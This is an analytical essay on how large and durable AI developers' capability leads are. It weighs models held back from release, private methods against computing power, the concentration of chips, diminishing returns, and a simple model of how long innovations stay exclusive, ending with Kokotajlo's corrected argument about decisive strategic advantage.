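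In November 2026, Epoch AI published a revised method that uses a Bayesian model. This kind of calculation produces many sets of plausible scores for all the AI models together. The fraction of sets in which one AI model outscores another gives the probability that its score is higher, which separate intervals can't provide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that the approach builds uncertainty into the results from the start. The recount by developer uses scores from before this revision. Redoing it with the new method could give each developer a probability of having led on each day, and close contests such as that of 5 February 2026 would count as roughly half a day for each side.

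### Models outside the record

A developer may finish a model months before releasing it, or give it only to selected partners. During that time, the public record shows its previous model. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a developer that wanted to keep a long lead would have good reason not to release its best system.

The effect on the measured lead is simple to work out:

measured lead = actual lead + follower's delay − leader's delay

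Each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If both developers wait three months, the delays cancel and the measured lead is correct. If the leader waits five months and the follower one, a measured lead of three months means an actual lead of seven. By the same formula, GPT-4's lead of 352 days would have been more than a year if OpenAI had held its model back two weeks longer than Anthropic held back Claude 3 Opus.

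OpenAI's o3 shows how long the delay can be. Epoch AI's table gives its publication date as 20 December 2024 and its release date as 16 April 2025, almost four months later. OpenAI reached that level 201 days before xAI released Grok 4 if we count from o3's publication, and 84 days before if we count from its release. The 201-day figure overstates the lead if xAI also had Grok 4 for some time before releasing it, or if OpenAI improved o3 between December and April.

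The best-known restricted model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs. Epoch AI and other organisations tested the model before its release, but the public table lists only an early version, with no score. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic tracked the model on an internal variant of the index that used mostly private benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones.

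During those months Anthropic's public models were behind OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 each scored about 2 to 3 points below the leader at the time, and only Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, matched the leader. The index therefore probably understated what Anthropic had for about two months. However, the lead may have been short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, came close to Mythos Preview in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. That comparison covers only cyber capability, and it leaves out the time Anthropic and its partners had Mythos Preview before April.

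If Mythos Preview was the best model from 1 April until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, including it in the recount lowers OpenAI's share of days in the lead, measured to the end of June, from 86% to 84%. At most, if it remained the best model through the end of June, the share falls to 78%. Including this one restricted model therefore makes little difference to a record of more than three years, but it could change the finding on who led in the spring of 2026.

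A restricted model can also have effects that the index misses because the model isn't included in it. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. It interprets this as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. Other strong models were available by then, so Mythos Preview may not account for all of the increase.

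OpenAI has also held models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* so compares the new Astra with GPT-6 Astra, two versions back, and the cheaper Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol. Public releases therefore included no new Astra for that period, although OpenAI's researchers had one. Because both leading developers have held models back, the delays in the formula partly cancel, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

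### Whether the index measures what matters for AGI

A developer's lead in one skill may not show up in a general score, so the separate indices that Epoch AI now publishes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks are a useful check. If automated programming is the main route to AGI, the software index is more relevant than the general one.

The leader also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in early December 2026, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so the comparison is not neutral. Still, a cost difference that large would matter even between models with equal scores on the capabilities index.

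No developer has much of a lead in some of the abilities that AGI would need, because no model has yet shown them. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve with experience by having them play a complex board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they do. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If the remaining obstacles are of this kind, the developer that overcomes them first could be one that is now level with its rivals or even slightly behind. The record of leads is better evidence about how quickly others would follow than about who would be first, provided that the method leaks or others rediscover it as quickly as they did with reasoning models.

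## How much of a lead comes from private methods and how much from computing power

A developer can be ahead because it knows methods its rivals do not, or because it trains its models with more computing power. A rival can use a new method within months of learning it, but it needs money and willing suppliers to get more chips. The record of leads on the capabilities index does not separate the two causes.

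The simplest evidence about methods is a count of each company's inventions. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) compared companies by publications, citations, number of authors, largest training runs and the adoption of their algorithmic innovations. Google, OpenAI and Meta stood out, while leading Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu had less impact than American ones on many measures. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models.

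Adoption is also a poor measure of private advantage. An innovation enters the count when other developers use it, and by then its inventor no longer has exclusive use of it. Google's researchers invented the transformer, for example, but OpenAI's models led the capabilities index for most of the time between March 2023 and June 2026.

Counts of published work also leave out whatever developers keep secret. Suppose two developers each make 20 advances, and one publishes all of them while the other publishes five. The first developer would account for 80% of the count, although each made half of the advances and the second has 15 to itself. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a press report that DeepMind had slowed its research releases to keep its competitive edge, and OpenAI has withheld its training methods since GPT-4. A developer whose share of published research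 is falling may therefore have more private knowledge.

### Private methods as a surplus over computation

Secret methods can still leave a trace in test results, because a developer that has them gets higher scores from the same amount of computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this trace in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected them for guessing. They estimated training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted this equation:

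ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + β log<sub>10</sub>(*c*) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here *y* is the score and *c* is the training computation. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at a score of 50%, 1.4 at 80% and 2.2 at 90%. The period effect represents progress that all developers share, and has one value for each of three release periods. The developer effect represents a company's "secret sauce", and has one value for each company. The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

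The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much computation raises the log-odds by 0.79. That would take a model from 80% to about 90%, while doubling the computation would take it only to about 84%.

The same number converts the other effects into computation:

efficiency factor = 10<sup>effect/β</sup>

Microsoft's developer effect, for instance, was 1.41, which means its models did as well as those of small developers that used about 60 times as much computation. By the same conversion, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much computation.

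The next table gives the factor for each major developer. The values for Microsoft and DeepSeek come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its published coefficients.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically clear difference (5% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23 | Yes |
| xAI | 13 | No |
| OpenAI | 10 | No |
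| Anthropic | 9 | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | Yes |
| Google | 6 | Yes |
| Meta | 5 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | No |

The spread from 2.3 to about 61 is good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but it is little evidence of how the leading developers compare. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are within a factor of about 1.5 of each other and are very uncertain. The standard error on OpenAI's estimate is so large that its efficiency could be anywhere from a fifth of the small developers' to more than 500 times theirs. One of the three could therefore have a large private advantage that this study did not detect.

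Mertens and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to divide up the variation in scores between models. This method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added to the equation. Across all 809 models, computing power accounted for 32% of the variation, developers for 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among the major developers alone, computing power accounted for 45%. The developers' share was as high as 34% in one of the smaller samples.

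Models from the same developer also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th, a larger gap than most of those between developers in the table. This suggests that even a company with good private methods cannot count on them to benefit every model, although some of the spread comes from models built for special purposes.

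### What a developer effect can hide

A developer effect includes everything that makes a company's models better than the computing power used to build them would predict. Mertens and colleagues mention fine-tuning, high-quality data and good engineering as well as proprietary techniques. Some of these are easier for rivals to copy than others, since a competitor might rediscover a training method but not a private collection of data.

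Distillation can make a developer look more efficient than it is. If a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger model that took a thousand times as much computation, the equation counts only the small model's own training. The developer then appears to have a secret method when it actually has access to a large model. The paper found weak signs that developers of smaller models have higher efficiency factors, as expected if distillation were common, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

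Tuning models to a benchmark has a similar effect. It gives a developer a larger developer effect without making it more efficient at anything else. Some of the scores for large models also came from the developers themselves. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread between models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

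The study's computation estimates are another weak point. The leading companies rarely disclose parameter counts or training data, so the study used outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. If the true computation behind OpenAI's models were a tenth of the estimates, OpenAI's efficiency factor would be about 100 instead of 10. Leaving out the 16 models did not change the overall pattern, but it removed much of the evidence about the developers closest to the frontier.

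The equation also gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If a company used a private method for six months before everyone else adopted it, most of the benefit would appear as shared progress or as model effects. The 14% therefore does not estimate how much knowledge is exclusive at a given moment, which is what determines a lead.

### What scale explains about the frontier

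For the best models, Mertens and colleagues found that computation mattered more than anything else. It accounted for 77% of the score of the top model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% of the score of the top model in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Between the two, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and estimated training computation rose about 5,000-fold. The change in log-odds divides up as follows:

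| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training computation | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's developer effect compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts differ slightly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

More computation alone accounts for the whole rise. The negative model effect means that GPT-4.5 did worse than OpenAI's other models would suggest for its size, or that it used less computation than the estimate. If it used a tenth of the estimate and β stays the same, the contribution of computation falls to +2.1 and the model effect shrinks to −0.5, but computation would still be by far the largest factor.

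Private methods mattered much more for small models. The computation needed to score about 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and developer effects and shared progress contributed about equally to that drop. A company with good private methods may therefore be able to sell last year's capabilities very cheaply without having the best model.

Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, from the sample because the data did not include the computation these models use while answering. With them included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard at the frontier, so the 88% is probably too high for current systems.

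The equation also attributes some of the gains from better methods to scale, because it assumes that a better method multiplies the value of computation by the same factor for every model. Methods like the transformer help more in larger training runs, and the equation counts much of that extra benefit as an effect of computation.

A larger difficulty is that these results compare models from different years. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation as Llama 2 70B, a gap too large for any plausible efficiency advantage to offset. The leading developers at any one date have much more similar resources, so scale may explain little of one developer's lead over its closest rival even if it explains nearly all of the frontier's rise. If two developers train with equal computation, the difference between their models must come from methods, data or luck.

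The paper concludes that no company or country is likely to keep dominating AI without better access to computing power. That conclusion is more secure than the 88% figure. A rival whose computing power grows fourfold a year offsets a twofold efficiency advantage in six months. To stay ahead by methods alone, a developer would have to keep finding new ones and keep each private long enough to matter.

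### Owning, renting and using chips

A developer that wanted to dominate through scale would need a dominant share of computing power, which can be measured in several ways. The best-documented measure is ownership. Google owned the most at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Meta owned about 10%, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

Most developers don't own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as renting mostly under long-term contracts. xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its computing power until SpaceX acquired it.

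Some owners rent chips to their direct competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google and has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. An owner that believed its own AI laboratory could pull far ahead would have a reason to stop renting to rivals once their contracts ended, but so far owners have mostly preferred the income. Google's quarter of the world's chips is therefore better seen as a possible source of dominance than a present one.

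Computing power in use is the more relevant measure for current leads. The table below shows Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column shows the calculated time each fleet would need to reach OpenAI's December 2025 size if it grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used | 90% interval | Months to reach OpenAI's level |
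|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 3.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.8 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 9.0 |

The median estimate of OpenAI's computing power is less than three times the estimate for xAI, and Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. These leads are about as long as those on the capabilities index, but the developers rank in a different order. Google DeepMind was near the top in computing power but about five months behind on the index by June 2026, while Anthropic had nearly caught up with OpenAI despite having fewer chips six months earlier. Five developers provide only weak evidence, but the pattern fits the view that computing power determines which developers can compete at the frontier and other factors determine how they rank.

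The estimates count chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses, so two fleets of the same size by this measure may differ in how well they train models.

A developer's own fleet of chips is much larger than what it uses to train one model. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI notes that a fleet equivalent to a million H100 chips could handle dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

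A smaller developer can match the leader's largest training run by concentrating its resources. If OpenAI's largest run took 10% of its fleet at the end of 2025, xAI could have matched it with 28% of its own, though it would have had less left for experiments and customers. The regression measures the computation used to train each model, while chip counts measure whole fleets, so a developer with three times the chips does not necessarily train models with three times the computation.

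Developers also divide their computing power differently between research and serving customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at most 27% went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had used two thirds of its December 2025 fleet for research and OpenAI had used half, Anthropic would have had about 0.79 million H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI 0.87 million. OpenAI would have had about 10% more computing power for research, although its whole fleet was almost 50% larger.

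### Whether one developer could get most of the chips

Computing power is becoming more concentrated. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working supply at the end of 2025, and that both were growing faster than the total. In its illustration, if they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's supply tripled, their joint share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

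One developer would need longer, almost five years, to reach half of the world's supply if it started from 12.5%, the middle of the range for OpenAI, and growth rates were the same. That growth would also become harder to sustain, because once the leaders use most of the chips, they can only grow as fast as total production. To keep quadrupling, they would need investment in AI data centres, already close to $1 trillion, to more than double every year.

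Rapid growth in supply also makes it hard to keep a large share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60% of all AI computing power is less than a year old. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, which was more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier. A developer that stops buying soon loses its share, and a rich newcomer can gain a large share without taking anyone's existing chips.

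OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that its computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports. Anthropic then agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in computing power seems to be shrinking. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, which at threefold growth implies $13–14 billion in the same quarter. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would match OpenAI's in about a year. Spending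 is only a rough guide to computing power, because prices differ between contracts.

Anthropic pays for part of its computing power with outside money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose to $17 billion but the company returned to an operating loss. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, its spending commitments had reached about $895 billion, nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments, with about $70 billion due within a year. Epoch AI nevertheless judged from Anthropic's case, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. If investors will pay for several developers' chips at once, money alone is unlikely to give one developer a majority of the chips.

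Delivery times protect a lead in computing power for a while. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. When demand exceeded its supply in 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at significantly higher prices. A developer short of chips can therefore close part of the gap quickly at a higher price, but it may have to wait more than a year for the rest.

### The argument from diminishing returns

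A dominant share of computing power would matter less if extra computation eventually bought very little. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will. They compare the best models with "meek" ones, whose developers spend the same modest sum on training every year. Their measure of performance is the loss, which says how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and they take its relationship to effective compute *C* from earlier experiments:

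loss = 1070 *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

As *C* grows, the other term shrinks towards zero, so both kinds of model approach the same floor of 1.7.

The growth assumptions come from past trends. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. Everyone benefits from both, so a fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

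The gap in loss first grows and then shrinks. It is greatest after

*t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6)

or about 3.3 years from the time when both had the same budget. After ten years, by the same equations, the leader is spending roughly 340,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap in loss is less than half of its peak. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that money alone may not keep a developer far ahead in the long run.

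The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an older study of how loss falls with computation, the peak comes after about ten years instead of 3.3. The paper also assumes that all improvements in methods reach the meek developer immediately, so it leaves out any lead from private methods.

In this model, the leader's lead in time can grow even as the gap in loss shrinks. The meek developer needs 1.93 years to gain as much effective compute as the leader gains in one. After ten years, it would need more than nine further years to match the leader's level at that point, although the two models' losses would by then be fairly close. A rival whose spending grows as fast as the leader's but is always a tenth as large stays about ten and a half months behind. For closely matched developers, the argument therefore predicts that a given lead in months will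 matter less over time, but not that it will get shorter.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence. On MMLU-Pro, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models at any price. When they instead compared models by number of parameters, their rough stand-in for training computation, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. The price comparison also describes what customers can buy, so it does not show that a developer with little computing power can build a model as good as the leader's.

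They are also unsure whether the argument covers newer training methods. A model that learns to predict human text has a fixed target, so the amount left to learn is limited, but reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach skills beyond that text. In contests between AI systems, a very small difference in loss might decide the winner.

### When a small difference in errors is a large difference in ability

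*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument but also limits it considerably. All three of the original paper's authors worked on it, and Thompson also worked on the study of 809 models, so these papers are not independent.

If one developer's effective compute *C* grows exponentially faster than another's, their scores on any performance measure with an upper limit will still converge, because both end up near the limit. On a measure without a limit, their scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), provided that its growth is reasonably regular. log(log *C*) grows extremely slowly, and many useful measures grow faster.

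Long tasks show why the choice of measure matters. Assume that a task consists of *n* independent steps, that a model fails each with probability ε, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/ε steps. The table applies this to a leader whose error rate is always half its rival's:

| | Rival's errors per step | Leader's errors per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
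|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 0.5% | 90% and 95% | 69 and 139 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.05% | 99.0% and 99.5% | 693 and 1,386 steps |

The leader's advantage falls from five percentage points to half a point on short tasks, but grows from about 70 steps to about 700 on long ones. Users who need only short tasks done will soon see no reason to pay for the leader's model, while those who want to hand over whole projects will see a larger difference than before. METR's time horizon measures performance on long tasks.

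In this simple model, doubling the time horizon means halving the error rate, which takes about 90 times as much computation with the exponent above. None of the five developers in the table of chip users had anything close to 90 times the computing power of another, so computing power alone could not have given one of them twice the time horizon of a close rival. Better methods can also reduce errors, and an AI model can correct some of its mistakes during real tasks.

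The capabilities index behaves more like the time horizon than like a test score. Fogelson and colleagues point out that capability on such a scale rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computation, so a developer whose spending grows faster pulls further ahead without limit. Open-weight and closed models have not converged so far, and the open ones were slightly further behind in early 2026 than they were on average from 2023 to 2025. This does not directly test the "meek models" argument, because developers of open models have also increased their spending.

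The relevant measure depends on what the leader wants to do. If AGI means meeting a fixed standard, such as reliably doing an ordinary office job, followers will meet it too, and the leader's advantage is temporary. If the aim is to beat competitors in research, trade or war, the better system may keep winning even if it is only slightly better. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a contract that always goes to the best model. Both cases occur in computer chess, where a cheap phone can now beat any human champion but still loses to a stronger program on a large computer.

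Private methods would slow the followers further. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may keep improvements in hardware, methods or data from spreading, but argue that followers still catch up on limited measures unless shared progress stops completely. The delay could still be large. Secrecy might reduce the improvement in methods that reaches everyone from 2.8-fold a year to 1.5-fold, while the leader's effective compute still grows 14-fold a year. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the largest gap in loss would then be about 1.8 times as great and come a year later. The developer with a fixed budget would fall a further 2.6 years behind each year, compared with 0.9 years when all methods spread at once.

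## Turning innovation data into an estimate of a developer's lead

A developer's lead from private methods depends on how many advances it makes, how large they are and how long it keeps them to itself. The simple model here combines these three factors. Its inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, so its results follow from those assumptions and are not forecasts.

### Arrival, share and exclusivity

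Suppose that all developers together make λ innovations a year, at random times. Developer A makes a share *s* of them, and each innovation stays exclusive to its discoverer for *D* years on average. After that, every developer has it. A finds *s*λ innovations a year and keeps each for *D* years, so at any moment it holds an average of

exclusive innovations = *s*λ*D*

In the same way, if 20 customers arrive at a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has ten customers in it on average. The number of exclusive innovations varies around its average, following a Poisson distribution.

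To give the innovations a value, let *g* be the yearly rise in the natural logarithm of effective compute that comes from better methods. If methods triple effective compute every year, *g* is ln 3, or about 1.10. Innovations that both A and its rival B can use don't change the gap between them. As Epoch AI points out, a tenfold gap in computing power is still tenfold after both sides benefit equally from the same trick. Only the exclusive innovations count, and on average they give A an edge of

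edge in log effective compute = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)*gD*

Dividing this by the pace of B's progress gives the lead in time. If better methods are the only source of progress, that pace is *g*, and it cancels out:

lead in time = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)*D*

If computing power also grows, and adds *c* a year to the logarithm for both developers, B closes the same gap sooner:

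lead in time = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)*D* × *g*/(*g* + *c*)

Suppose A makes 30% of innovations, B makes 20%, and each innovation stays exclusive for nine months. A's lead is the difference in their shares, 10%, multiplied by nine months, or about 27 days. If computing power also grows fourfold a year while methods improve threefold, the lead falls to 12 days.

The lead in capability is also small. With 20 equal innovations a year, each one raises effective compute by 5.6%. On average, A exclusively holds 4.5 of them, which together multiply its effective compute by 1.28. B exclusively holds three, which multiply its effective compute by 1.18, so A's lead over B is about 9%.

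Chance has a large effect at this scale. A holds more exclusive innovations than B about 64% of the time, B holds more about 23% of the time, and they are tied the rest of the time. Without growth in computing power, the standard deviation of A's lead is about 50 days, almost twice the average lead. A developer that makes 50% more advances than its rival would therefore often be behind in exclusive innovations.

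But A is extremely unlikely to gain a very large edge by chance from innovations this small. For the innovations that only A has to be worth a factor of ten, it would need 42 of them at once, when it normally has four or five. The probability of that is less than one in a trillion trillion.

### Fewer, larger innovations

The result changes when progress comes in large steps. If one innovation arrives every three years and multiplies effective compute by ten, A exclusively holds an average of 0.3 × ⅓ × 0.75, or 0.075, such innovations. A has at least one exclusive innovation about 7% of the time, and some developer has one about 22% of the time.

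A's average lead over B from methods alone is still 27 days, but it now consists of long periods with no lead and occasional periods with a very large one. While only A has the innovation, a rival whose computing power grows fourfold a year would need 20 months to catch up through added computing power alone. In most cases, the innovation would leak or the rival would rediscover it before then.

The next table keeps total progress at a factor of three a year and changes only the number of steps. Developer A still makes 30% of innovations and keeps each to itself for nine months.

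| Innovations in the field | Effect of each on effective compute | Chance that A's exclusive stock is worth a factor of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a year | 1.06-fold | Practically zero |
| 4 a year | 1.3-fold | About 1 in 2 million |
| 1 a year | 3-fold | 0.2% |
| 1 every 2.1 years | 10-fold | 10% |

The average lead is the same in every row, so knowing it is very little help in estimating the chance of a dominant lead, which depends almost entirely on lumpiness.

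These are probabilities for a single moment, and the probability over a longer period is much higher. If a tenfold innovation arrives every three years, A finds an average of one per decade and has a 63% chance of finding at least one in that time. If AGI will arrive on a particular date for unrelated reasons, the relevant figure is the 7% chance that A has a large private advantage on that date. The 63% figure is more relevant if a tenfold advantage would be enough by itself to reach AGI first.

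Tenfold steps probably come less often than every three years. Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown of AI progress between 2012 and 2023 contains only one step that large, the switch to transformers. If such steps come once a decade, some developer would hold one exclusively about 7% of the time, and developer A would do so about 2% of the time.

### Which inputs the evidence supports

Cases from AI and older industries suggest that *D* could be anywhere from about four to 18 months. DeepSeek took about four months to follow o1, and the firms Mansfield studied learned of their rivals' plans after 12 to 18 months. Some discoveries in cryptography stayed secret for years. A few such long-kept secrets can raise the average well above the typical case. If nine ideas in ten stay exclusive for four months and one in ten for four years, the average is 8.4 months.

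The lags of follower models are a poor measure of *D*, because followers usually have less computing power as well as fewer private methods. The follower in the earlier distillation example, with effectively 2.5 times less computing power than the leader, would be 4.4 months behind if each year methods improve threefold and computing power grows fourfold. The open-weight lag that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 averaged four months. The difference in computing power could therefore explain the whole lag, even if the leader had no private methods. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly concludes that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are close behind despite having less computing power and worse data.

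Nobody has measured *s* directly. Computing power is a rough substitute, since developers need it for experiments. Of the chips that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16% and xAI 10%. If each developer's share of advances matched its share of chips, OpenAI's share would exceed Anthropic's by 9 percentage points and xAI's by 18. The real gaps are probably smaller, because universities and other companies also make some of the advances.

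The table shows the lead in time for different inputs, assuming better methods are the only source of progress. If computing power also grows fourfold a year while methods improve threefold, every figure falls to 44% of the value shown.

| Average exclusivity period | Shares differ by 10 points | By 20 points | By 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 days | 24 days | 61 days |
| 9 months | 27 days | 55 days | 137 days |
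| 18 months | 55 days | 110 days | 274 days |
| 4 years | 146 days | 292 days | 2 years |

The example threshold for dominance given earlier was making half of all advances and leading every rival by twelve months. If a developer makes 50% of advances and its strongest rival makes 20%, the developer meets that threshold only if advances stay exclusive to whoever made them for an average of 3.3 years, or 7.5 years if computing power is also growing. British and American agencies kept cryptographic methods secret for roughly that long, but no AI developer is known to have kept its advances exclusive for such a period.

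The pace of progress from methods, *g*, is also in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that pace, A's exclusive stock is worth only 6%, and with fourfold growth in computing power its lead shrinks to about four days. The 30% figure is a low value for *g* because the essay counts some other improvements separately, such as methods that let models handle longer texts.

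If A and B keep their methods secret for different lengths of time, A's lead from methods alone becomes *s*<sub>A</sub>*D*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>*D*<sub>B</sub>. With 18 months of exclusivity for A and four for B, A leads by 4.6 months with the original shares, and by 3.5 months even if each developer makes 25% of the advances.

If A has *k* times as much computing power as B, this adds ln *k*/(*g* + *c*) to A's lead. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 46% more computing power than Anthropic, which adds 56 days at the growth rates above. Together with the 12 days from methods, this gives OpenAI an estimated lead of 68 days. Its median measured lead was 84 days, but the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate because two of the inputs are guesses, total computing power is a poor proxy for what goes into training runs, and the measured lead includes the time until some rival happened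 to release a new model.

### Hoarded ideas and Kokotajlo's correction

Daniel Kokotajlo used a related model in a 2019 essay for AI Impacts to answer the claim that a dominant project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project publishes or hoards the innovations it finds, and can use its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard has access to the most innovations, even if the others together find many more, because the others cannot use each other's hoards.

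Kokotajlo thought a great power 30 years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If AI brings a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. He considered a one-year gap between the best and second-best project normal in technology, especially for rare projects with massive funding.

He expected such a lead to survive because he saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, since people would still work in ordinary companies and use much the same internet. He also expected investors, a parent company or a government to support the leader for around five years while it kept its innovations secret. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in such a gradual transition at 30% or more.

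Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, and each makes progress in proportion to the ideas it has, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Suppose one project has 110 ideas, another has 100, and both totals grow by 10% a year. The second project is one year behind. Ten years later they have about 285 and 259 ideas, so the gap has grown from 10 ideas to 26, but the second project is still one year behind.

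The result is very different if the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. For example, each year 9 new ideas might become public, which both developers can use, while the leader finds 1 more itself and the follower finds half of one. If the leader has 30 more ideas than the follower, the follower needs a little over three years to reach the leader's present level. If all research then speeds up tenfold, the leader is 35 ideas ahead after a year. But the follower now gains 95 ideas a year, so it needs less than four and a half months to reach the level the leader has at that point.

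Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

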